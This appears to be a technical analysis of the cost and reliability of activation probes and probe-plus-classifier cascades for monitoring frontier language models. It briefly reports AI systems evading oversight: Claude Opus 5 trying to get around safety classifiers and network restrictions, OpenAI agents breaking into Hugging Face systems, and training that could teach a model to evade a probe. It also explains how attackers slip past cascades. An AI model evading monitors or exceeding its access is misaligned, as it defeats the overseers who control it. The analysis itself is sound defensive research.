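AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, but a monitor that reads all of a company's traffic can use only the strictest ones. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless texts each follow a bell curve of the same width. A probe with an AUROC of 0.944, the 72B result on truth, would then catch 47% of harmful texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 20% at a rate of 0.1%. With an AUROC of 0.967, the extrapolated result for a trillion parameters, it would catch 61% and 31%. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, so these figures are only illustrative.

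Wu and Wei also fitted their formulas to the share of cases missed at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, for four of the six tasks on Qwen2.5. The formulas fit about as well as they had for AUROC. Misses at strict thresholds may therefore plausibly also fall smoothly with model size, but a team would need to measure its own constants.

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes cases, using synthetic conversations, and tested it on six other datasets, including medical notes and attempts to provoke a chatbot. Its mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. They conclude that the probe couldn't work alone where a false alarm affects the user directly, but that it could be used to select conversations for a closer look.

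McKenzie and colleagues also compared the Llama-3.3-70B probe with language models prompted to judge each conversation. By AUROC, the probe beat Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B but lost to Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. At a false positive rate of 1%, even Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probe, and the best language model caught 55% of positive cases. They also tried probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and report that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors regardless of which model's activations they used.

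A larger model's activations may be easier to classify, but the model is also better at judging a text when asked. The 70B model's direct answer was more accurate than the probe on its activations. The probe still needs far less compute, but a developer who needs the best possible detection can't assume that a probe will be enough just because the model is better.

*SingProbe Technical Report* suggests that probes work modestly better on larger models. Ant Group trained the same probe design on a small model, Ling-3.0-tiny, and on the 124-billion-parameter Ling-3.0-flash.

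| Test | Ling-3.0-tiny | Ling-3.0-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, average F1 | 0.856 | 0.867 |
| Harmful replies, average F1 | 0.851 | 0.873 |
| Locating harm within a reply, token-level AUROC | 0.9479 | 0.9481 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 0.04% | 0.01% |

The probe on the larger model was better at classifying whole requests and replies, but no better at finding the point where a reply turns harmful, which a monitor must do to stop replies partway through. On BeaverTails, one of the eight datasets of replies, the larger model's probe had a slightly lower F1 score. Two models are too few to confirm or contradict the power law, but these results suggest that gains on minimal pairs may shrink on ordinary safety benchmarks.

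### The one-off cost of a new probe

The compute needed to run the training examples through a model scales with its parameter count, N, times the number of labels. Larger models need fewer labels, but if the number needed to get half-way falls as 1/√N, total compute still rises as √N. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, the measured increase in compute was only about fourfold from the 0.5B model to the 72B model, which is 147 times as large.

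The earlier table shows a similar pattern for the four tasks on which both the 7B and 72B models reached an error of 0.10. The 72B model is 9.5 times as large, but its probe's training examples took between 1.2 times (general harm) and 3.8 times (policy violation) as much compute. This compute therefore fell relative to what the model uses to serve customers.

It is also small in absolute terms. At the 14,000 tokens per second that Goodfire reached with a trillion-parameter model, processing 10,000 examples of 512 tokens would take about six minutes, and processing a million would take ten hours. People would take far longer to label the examples. At one example a minute, one person would need 167 hours, or about a month of work, to label 10,000. Reducing the number of labels therefore helps a developer more than multiplying parameters by labels would indicate, unless a language model does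 the labelling.

McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write and label their training data. Generating the data took about three hours, and training a probe on saved activations took up to two hours on one A100. They spent about $7,000 on compute for the whole project, including failed experiments and the language models they trained for comparison. Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the target datasets improved the probe, and with more of them it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data still helped when combined with 256 real examples.

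The storage needed for activations depends heavily on the probe design. For Qwen2.5-72B, a last-token probe on one layer needs 16 kilobytes per example, or 16 gigabytes for a million examples. An all-layer probe that scores every token needs up to 671 megabytes for a 512-token example, which comes to as much as 6.7 terabytes for ten thousand examples and 671 terabytes for a million. Wu and Wei made at least two passes over the data to train their all-layer probes, and at least four when they had 10,000 examples or fewer. A developer who can't store the activations has to run the model again for each pass, which multiplies the compute.

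A larger model doesn't reduce the number of harmless examples needed to set a probe's alarm threshold at a low false positive rate. Each new probe needs its own threshold. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value, the developer needs roughly 100 false alarms, which means about 100,000 harmless texts. Ordinary traffic can supply most of them, but someone still has to check that the flagged ones are harmless.

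### Reusing a probe on a different model

A developer normally can't avoid new labels by reusing an old probe on a new model, because the two models' activation vectors differ in length, and even models with vectors of equal length arrange the information differently. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that a standard probe moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, did no better than chance.

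Bakker and Louizos of Qualcomm get around this by representing each text by its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They run a few hundred anchors through both models and save the activations. For a new text, they join the activations of all layers into one long vector and measure the angle between it and each anchor's vector. With 600 anchors, any text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. They train a probe on these lists from the first model, then apply it unchanged to the second. The second model needs to process the anchors once, but its activations don't need labels.

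Bakker and Louizos trained a probe on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to predict the correct answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. When applied to the 70B model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.948, almost as high as the 0.960 of a probe trained directly on that model. A developer could in principle do all the training that needs labels on a model that costs very little to run. A probe trained on the 70B model performed near chance on the 1B model.

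Results on safety data were weaker. The monitors predicted whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier, would classify a model's reply as unsafe. The table gives AUROC for probes trained on the target model and for probes transferred from another model. The transferred probe was the one that had worked best across the models with labels.

| Dataset | Standard probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe, transferred |
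|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

On BeaverTails, a transferred probe has nearly four times the error of a standard probe, 0.136 compared with 0.035. If each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.75, as it did for general harm on Qwen2.5, a developer would need a model almost five doublings larger to offset that increase. Bakker and Louizos also report that transferred probes fall further behind when measured by the share of harmful cases they catch at a 10% false positive rate, and a deployed monitor would usually need a much lower rate than that.

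Transfer can also fail, and a developer would find out only by labelling some of the new model's outputs. On models from families outside the original group, AUROC for BeaverTails fell to 0.630 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B, although few of those models' replies were unsafe, so the estimates are rough. When the task was to predict whether a maths solution would be correct, a transferred probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance. Probes trained on that model reached about 0.785, so its activations did contain information that the transferred probe missed.

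In the safety tests, the monitor also adds computation by comparing every token of a reply with all 600 anchors at every layer. For Qwen2.5-72B, this would take about 393 million multiplications per token, 600 times as many as an all-layer linear probe and about 0.5% of the model's own compute. For the 7B model, the share would be about 0.8%. Storing the anchors at two bytes per number would add 790 megabytes of memory use on the larger model.

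Those figures are still low, but anchors are a poor choice for a model with heavy traffic, because they use extra compute on every token to avoid a one-time labelling job. They make more sense as a stopgap, since a transferred probe could cover a new model from its first day while the developer collects the few hundred or few thousand labels for a standard probe. Anchors may also help after minor updates. On Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, anchor probes held up better than standard ones after Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned the models on examples of refusals.

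## What does a monitoring system cost once flagged traffic goes to a second check?

When a probe sends flagged traffic to a second check, that check normally uses nearly all of the extra compute. Developers build monitors this way because a probe raises too many false alarms to refuse requests by itself. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the probe scores all traffic, and a second stage that needs more compute, usually an external classifier, judges only the cases that look suspicious. The share of traffic that reaches the second stage is the escalation rate, f. It ranges from 5.5% to 26% in published systems, and it affects the monitor's total compute far more than further savings on the probe do.

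### The cascade formula

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), calculate the cost of a cascade as

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

The escalation rate, f, is measured on harmless traffic only, because harmful requests are assumed to be too rare to affect the total. Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the model's compute, the system escalates 5.5% of traffic, and the second-stage classifier needs 25% as much compute as the model. Monitoring then adds 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%, to the model's compute.

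| System | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 1.375% | 1.475% |
| Probe ten times cheaper | 0.01% | 1.375% | 1.385% |
| Escalation rate halved | 0.1% | 0.688% | 0.788% |

Cutting the probe's compute by a factor of ten lowers the total by 6%. Halving either the escalation rate or the second-stage classifier's compute per check lowers it by 47%.

The 0.1% and 25% come from the 2025 study, which used Claude 3 models, but the 5.5% comes from a later Anthropic system with a different classifier. The 1.5% therefore illustrates the formula and isn't an estimate for any real system.

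According to *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of filters for attacks on websites, the second stage adds more overhead than the first when one second-stage check has more than 1/f times the overhead of a first-stage check, where f is the fraction of traffic escalated. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the ratio has to exceed about 18, and in the example it is 250. For the rolling probe and text classifier that Guan and colleagues compared, the ratio was about 760,000, so the probe would account for half of the total overhead only if the system escalated about one exchange in 760,000.

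A second stage can add substantial compute even when the first is free. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue AI agents, text-matching rules settled 74.2% of the agents' steps at no cost, and a language model judged the remaining 25.8%. If the second stage used 25% as much compute as the monitored model, that escalation rate would add about 6.5% to the model's compute, more than four times the total in the example. The rate comes from a test set and might differ in ordinary traffic.

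The first stage's overhead has to include extracting activations, and a lower escalation rate doesn't reduce it because the first stage handles all traffic. Gao measured the delay from capturing one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model. The delay was indistinguishable from noise with one request and 0.067% with eight at once. This excludes the time to score the activations, but it suggests that extraction can add almost no delay. If the developer instead used a tool that slowed the model by 20%, as *vLLM-Lens* did when it extracted one layer, the first stage would account for most of the overhead in the example.

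### What can take the place of a separate classifier?

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a separate classifier's performance a developer could get by reusing the guarded model's own activations. Each detector had to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons. They trained it on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless, and tested it on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that people had written while attacking other Claude models. They scored each detector by the share of harmful prompts it caught, averaged over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

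For comparison, they trained four external classifiers of increasing size, with about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the guarded model's compute.

| Detector | Share of the model's compute | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
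| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | Close to the 25% classifier |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the two better probes as comparable to the 2% classifier. The suffix probe uses more compute than the others because the model also has to process a question about biological harm added to the end of each prompt. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

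The table uses made-up compute values for the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer, because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential. The 0.1% is probably far too high as a count of operations, since it is about 9,000 times the share that a one-layer linear probe needs on Qwen2.5-72B. The 4.25% would fit a model with about 24 layers, and the figure would be lower for a deeper model. The detection results don't depend on these values, but any claim about how much compute the methods save does.

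The study also used these detectors as first stages that escalated prompts to the full-size model, retrained as a classifier. Each escalated prompt therefore took as much compute as running the model again. Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut total compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in detection.

Whether the probe or the retrained layer is the better first stage depends on the budget. If the whole cascade can add at most 5% overhead, a probe that adds 0.1% leaves enough to escalate 4.9% of prompts, while a retrained layer that adds 4.25% leaves enough for only 0.75%. The probe was the best first stage for budgets below 5%, even though the retrained layer is the better detector. With larger budgets, the retrained layer generally did better.

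### Constitutional Classifiers++ on a month of traffic

Anthropic's later system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, runs a linear probe before a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe scores each exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier scores the prompt and reply together, and the system averages the two scores, giving the probe's 55% of the weight.

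Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month starting in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scored live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have meant about 110 times as many refusals.

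The paper compares four designs. It measures robustness by how often red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, found a high-risk vulnerability. A vulnerability is high-risk if the attack got detailed answers to most of the dangerous test questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the oldest | Traffic refused | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
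| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The cascade formula accounts for the drop in compute from the third design to the fourth. In the third, the small classifier needed about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the larger classifier would need to check everything. The first stage used 77% of that total. With a probe in front, the first stage uses almost no compute and the total falls to 0.055. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, and Anthropic reports roughly eightfold. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that used no compute, at the same escalation rate, would have reduced the total about 4.3-fold, and the lower escalation rate accounts for the rest. Because the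 probe uses so little compute, any further savings have to come from the second stage.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports added compute of roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. This agrees with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.83%. Dividing 0.83% by the escalation rate shows that the second stage needs about 15% as much compute as the guarded model, which is why the total is lower than in the example with 25%. The 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, but the month of shadow deployment was on Sonnet 4.5, which needs less compute, so the same classifier would be a larger fraction of the model's compute there.

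Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the original study of the first generation. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so refusals fell by about a third on the same measure. The cascade of two text classifiers refused even less traffic than the cascade with a probe.

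Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it doesn't show that the probe made it harder. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is unsurprising. Even at the oldest system's rate, the average would be 3.7, and if attempts were independent, red-teamers would find one or none about 12% of the time. The safer reading is that the new system is about as robust as the previous cascade while using an eighth of the compute.

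### Long prompts and the true escalation rate

Google DeepMind found a saving similar to Anthropic's with its probes for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then compared them with Gemini models that read each prompt and gave a verdict. The best probes made almost as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run.

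The difficulty was the length of some test prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly harmless code with a harmful request somewhere in it. The table shows the results on these prompts, except in the last column, which gives the error over all test sets, weighted so that false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
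|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe over short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Averaging hid the harmful request among the surrounding code. The moving average detected the request but had hundreds of thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues preferred to change the pooling rule. Their chosen probe takes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest one, and it needed only short prompts for training.

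In a cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the cases in between. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, its error was lower than that of either detector alone, though the error bars overlap widely. A cascade can reportedly also have a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost.

These two figures look inconsistent, since deferring 8% of prompts should cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. They may describe different settings, or the deferred prompts may be mostly short and so contain much less than 8% of the tokens. Conversely, a system that escalates 5% of conversations would send 30% of its tokens to the second stage if those conversations were six times as long as average. A cost estimate should therefore use a share of tokens for f, but the published rates are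 mostly shares of requests or exchanges.

Length matters even more with AI agents, whose transcripts grow with every action. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 versions of text monitors on such transcripts. Some read only the agent's latest message, while others reread the whole conversation after each new one. If a transcript has 40 messages of 500 tokens each, reading it once requires processing 20,000 tokens, while rereading everything after each message requires 410,000. Anthropic's exchange classifier avoids most of this repetition by storing the results of processing earlier text, but storing them uses memory.

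Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed a successful deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Their cost and error figures come from test sets, though, not from that deployment. They studied only prompts, so the results don't show how well the probes would work on Gemini's replies.

### Why developers keep the second stage

Monitors that read the text did better than activation probes in several comparisons from 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than any of Google DeepMind's probes, and Qwen3Guard had a higher AUROC than the probes on Qwen2.5-32B. Both differences are small, but a larger one appears when an operator fixes a threshold and applies it to new data.

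Guan and colleagues chose thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe exchanges. On the test data, the probe that averages activations flagged 19%, while Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6% and their own fine-tuned text classifier flagged 6.2%. With a target of 1%, the rolling probe flagged 6.8%. In a cascade, these extra flags add compute because each one triggers the second check. If f were 19% instead of 5%, the total in the earlier example would rise from 1.35% to 4.85%.

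The text classifiers weren't always steadier. When the monitors had to judge replies as they were being generated, the fine-tuned classifier caught only 58% of the harmful replies and flagged 16% of the safe ones. The rolling probe caught more of the harmful replies and flagged fewer of the safe ones.

Gao found a more extreme failure in a study of alarm thresholds. He monitored an AI agent that sometimes read a web page or message containing a planted instruction, and tried to predict whether it would obey. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The probe usually ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, but some harmless cases scored higher than all 38.

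Thresholds meant to produce 10% false alarms produced 18.7% with another probe and 20% when Gao combined that probe with text features. A monitor that used only text did no better, at 20%. The new tasks differed from those used to set the thresholds. Gao counted a false alarm if any of ten attempts at a task triggered an alarm without the agent obeying, so these rates don't apply to an agent that tries each task once.

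Checking a task repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor has a 5% false positive rate per check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. A developer who sets the threshold on single messages could therefore send nearly half of all long agent tasks to the second stage.

An operator also needs enough harmless examples to set a threshold. Gao uses the standard result that being 95% confident a threshold's false positive rate is below α takes at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α) independent harmless examples. That is 59 examples for a rate of 5% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. One of his four tests had only 23, so he declined to set a threshold for it. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee the false positive rate if live traffic differs from the examples, as it did in the agent test.

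Using one threshold for all topics may be part of the problem. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. A probe may score the harmful request higher within each pair, while harmful and harmless scores still overlap across pairs. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 0.9 and 0.8 for malware, and 0.6 and 0.5 for lock-picking, a threshold of 0.7 blocks the harmless malware request and lets through the harmful lock-picking one. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 catches both harmful requests but still blocks the harmless malware request. A second stage that reads the request can consider what the user wants to do with the material, which a single score doesn't express.

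Finally, the early probe results did not include adaptive testing, in which attackers work directly against the detector and adjust to its responses. The red-team prompts in the 2025 study came from people who had attacked other models and knew nothing about the probes. The study acknowledges that probes might do worse than text classifiers under direct attack. In Google DeepMind's tests, the chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

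### Do probes and text classifiers make different errors?

A probe and a text classifier can work better together than either does alone, which is the best reply to these objections. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues scored about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks with a probe and two external classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attempts less similarly than the two external classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than any other combination, including the two external classifiers together. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the same test data, which inflates the result somewhat, but equal weights did almost as well.

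Used alone, the probe also stopped more attacks than the smaller external classifier and almost as many as the Haiku one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. These false positives are tolerable in a first stage because the second stage can clear them.

Gao found further evidence in a test on high-stakes conversations. With thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, a monitor using word patterns caught 38% of cases, a probe caught 50%, and the two combined caught 64%. The word-pattern monitor was much weaker than a language model, so adding a probe to a good text classifier would probably help less.

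A cascade can be more accurate than its second stage alone if the two stages make different errors. This happened at some settings in the 2025 study, without any averaging of scores. If the first stage clears many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged by mistake, but few harmful ones, the cascade raises fewer false alarms and catches nearly as many harmful prompts.

The same property can work against the operator, because the second stage never checks what the first one clears. In *Escalate or Close*, a fast language model flagged 99% of one family of web attacks that was absent from its training data. When a lightweight filter passed it only the most suspicious 20% of traffic, the system flagged 19% of those attacks with one filter and 79% with another. A third filter, a set of rules trained on no attacks, kept the figure at 97%, but with that filter the system flagged only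 29% of another kind of attack. These filters screen web requests rather than model activations, but an attacker who can reliably keep a probe's score low would get past any cascade that starts with that probe in the same way, however good the second stage is.

This is why the red-teaming of Anthropic's full system is stronger evidence than the correlation between scores. The attackers had to get past either the probe or the classifier behind it, and only one high-risk attack succeeded. The test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmful requests are fairly distinct from everyday use. Cyberattack requests closely resemble legitimate security work, and Google DeepMind's results suggest that the same design would do worse on them.

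The type of text classifier used as the second stage also matters. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, monitors that judged what an agent was doing had an AUROC of 0.99 on instructions planted in emails or other tool results, while monitors that judged whether the content looked harmful had 0.52, close to chance. Escalating those cases to a monitor that only judges content would add compute and barely improve detection.

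### Does the escalated share fall as models grow?

The escalation rate might change with model size, but no study has measured it across several sizes with everything else fixed. Anthropic's rate fell from about 10% to 5.5% between its two cascades, but both the first stage and the guarded model changed.

The share of harmless traffic escalated should fall as models grow, because probes on larger models separate harmful text from harmless text better. A rough calculation again assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the operator wants the first stage to catch 95% of harmful requests. With the probe errors that Wu and Wei's formulas give for plainly harmful requests, the system would have to escalate 34% of harmless traffic on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 4.5% on Qwen2.5-72B. For jailbreaks, which attackers will choose, the share would fall only from 67% to 33%.

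A better probe also doesn't have to lower the escalation rate, because the operator can keep the rate the same and use the improvement to catch more attacks. If the operator sets f by budget, for example by deciding that the second stage can handle 5% of traffic, then f doesn't depend on model size.

The second check's average compute is the escalation rate multiplied by the compute the classifier uses per check. As with any external classifier, its compute falls relative to the guarded model's as that model grows, unless the developer enlarges the classifier in proportion. A classifier that stays at a tenth of the model's size adds 0.55% at an escalation rate of 5.5%, so the monitoring system's total overhead is at least 0.55% even if the probe adds no compute.

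Some evidence suggests that the second-stage model doesn't have to grow with the model it guards. In Google DeepMind's cascades, Gemini 2.5 Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, though the error bars overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three, was clearly worse as a classifier on its own, so there is a limit to how small the second stage can be. It is unknown whether that limit rises as the guarded model becomes more capable, or what effect attacks that a small classifier can't interpret would have.

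For now, a developer planning for a larger model should treat the escalation rate multiplied by the second-stage compute as the minimum total overhead, and should not assume either number will fall. With the values in the first example, that minimum is about 1.4% of the model's compute. If a jailbreak problem forced the system to escalate a third of its traffic, it would rise to about 8%.

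## What does a low overhead change for developers deploying frontier models?

A low overhead lets a developer screen all of its traffic instead of a sample, and look for many kinds of harm instead of one or two. It doesn't reduce the work of labelling examples, reviewing alarms and dealing with wrongly blocked customers, which can easily cost more than running the probes.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on inference, and its monitors run on the same hardware as its models.

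| Added compute | Cost per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000011% | $1,100 | One linear probe on one layer of a 72B model |
| 0.01% | $1 million | About 900 such probes |
| 1% | $100 million | Anthropic's probe with a classifier behind it |
| 25% | $2.5 billion | A text classifier a quarter of the model's size, on all traffic |

Replacing the 25% classifier with the 1% system would save this developer $2.4 billion a year. Going from 1% to 0.01% would save another $99 million, but only if the developer gave up the second check.

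The two smallest figures include only arithmetic. SingProbe increased a 124-billion-parameter model's time per token by up to 0.45%. If the developer needed 0.45% more machines to compensate, it would pay an extra $45 million a year.

### All traffic or a sample?

Sampling makes sense when each check is expensive. Running the 25% classifier on a tenth of conversations would cost $250 million instead of $2.5 billion. The same sampling would cut the cost of a linear probe from $1,100 to $110.

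Monitoring only a sample of conversations also can't block most harmful replies. At 10% coverage, the monitor misses nine out of ten harmful conversations, however accurate it is. Sampling is better at identifying persistent attackers, because someone who needs 20 conversations has an 88% chance of having at least one sampled. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects that a person seeking biological weapons would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would get in the way. Sampling could support the bans, but it would miss too many conversations to support frequent refusals.

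OpenAI uses activation classifiers in two ways. First, they run on all conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models of that family, to help pick out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity for a stronger monitor to read. Second, a separate system can interrupt a reply as the model writes it, but OpenAI reserves this for "higher risk use cases".

### Scoring live or reviewing afterwards?

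A developer using a probe should usually score conversations live and keep the scores, even if it plans to review the conversations later. A text classifier can check saved conversations overnight, when machines are idle, but a probe needs activations, which the server normally discards almost at once. To run the probe later, the developer would have to save the activations or run the conversations through the model again. Saving one layer's activations from a model like Qwen2.5-72B takes 16 kilobytes per token, or 16 petabytes for a trillion tokens. Saving only the probe's scores for those tokens takes 4 terabytes.

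Developers with live scores can also act on them. When OpenAI's activation classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, the server stops sending text to the user while a separate check tests whether the content is harmful. If that check took two seconds and 5.5% of replies triggered it, the average delay across all replies would be 0.11 seconds, but each affected user would wait two seconds.

Monitoring an agent matters most just before it acts, because raising an alarm afterward won't restore a deleted database. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra runs alongside the agent without delaying it, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. A probe inside the serving engine could have a score ready by the time the agent requests a tool, so the developer could hold irreversible actions until the score arrived.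 The agent would then wait once per action instead of once per token.

### One probe or a thousand?

On Qwen2.5-72B, 1,000 one-layer probes would have 8.2 million weights, use 16 megabytes of memory and add about 0.011% to compute. The notional developer would pay $1.1 million a year for them. If they all read the same layer, the GPU can compute every score in a single matrix multiplication, but probes spread over 80 layers would need many more kernel launches.

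False alarms limit the number of probes a developer can run much sooner than compute does. If each of 1,000 probes wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations and their errors are independent, 63% of harmless conversations will trigger at least one probe. Sending all of those to a second check that uses a quarter of the model's compute would add 16% to total compute, or $1.6 billion a year.

Real probes make overlapping errors, so the true figure would be lower. To guarantee a combined rate of 1% without relying on that overlap, the developer would have to keep each probe's rate at or below 0.001%. By the rule Gao uses, confirming that rate takes about 300,000 harmless examples, though the same examples could be used for every probe. Each probe would also miss more attacks at the stricter threshold. A better approach is to train one small classifier on the 1,000 scores and set a single threshold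 on its output.

### Public traffic, internal agents and training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but wasn't applying them to this internal evaluation.

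OpenAI now monitors all internal use of Astra models that involves tools. Alarms go to staff who can stop the work, and OpenAI paused projects that didn't meet the new requirements until they did. Anthropic also monitors its own use of Claude Opus 5, and occasionally caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. Developers who monitor only their customers' use would miss this kind of behaviour.

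Probes would add an even smaller share of compute in training than in ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, the model generates text and then learns from it, and the learning step takes roughly three times as much compute per token as the generation. A probe that scores each generated token would therefore add about a quarter of the percentage overhead it adds in ordinary use.

The harder problem is that training changes the model's weights, so developers would have to keep checking the probe and retrain it when it drifts. They would also have to keep its scores out of the reward. Otherwise, training could teach the model to evade the probe while keeping the behaviour the probe is meant to detect.

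### Labels, reviewers and blocked users

Much of the remaining cost is people's time, which doesn't fall in proportion as the model grows. At one example a minute and $50 an hour, labeling 10,000 examples costs about $8,300, more than seven times the yearly cost of the arithmetic for the resulting probe.

OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Between 9 July and 22 September 2026, it released four models that needed their own: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. A developer can run its old labelled prompts through a new model, but replies and agent transcripts may need new labels because the new model behaves differently.

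Each release also needs new tests. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 700,000 hours would cost $1.4 million, which is more than the notional developer would pay in a year for the arithmetic of 1,000 probes.

The cost of human review depends on traffic. Suppose the developer handles a billion exchanges a day and refuses 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic measured in its month-long trial. If people check one in a hundred of those 500,000 daily refusals, at five minutes each and $50 an hour, the developer pays $7.6 million a year. Checking every refusal would cost $760 million, more than seven times the compute cost of the 1% system.

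Wrongly blocking customers may cost even more. If the developer has $20 billion in revenue and loses 0.5% of it because blocked customers leave, it loses $100 million, as much as the whole 1% system costs.

Recent safeguards seem to block more legitimate requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for Sol. These figures reflect both the model's own refusals and the effects of all its safeguards, so they don't show how much the activation classifiers contributed. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may interrupt long-running agents, as well as work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

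### What developers disclose

At least three frontier developers have run activation monitors on live traffic.

| Developer | Models | Risks | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, GPT-6 Astra and Sol | Biological, chemical, cyber | Describes the classifiers without a figure |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (trial), Claude Opus 5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (trial); cyber (Opus 5) | About 1% of compute on Opus 4.0 traffic |
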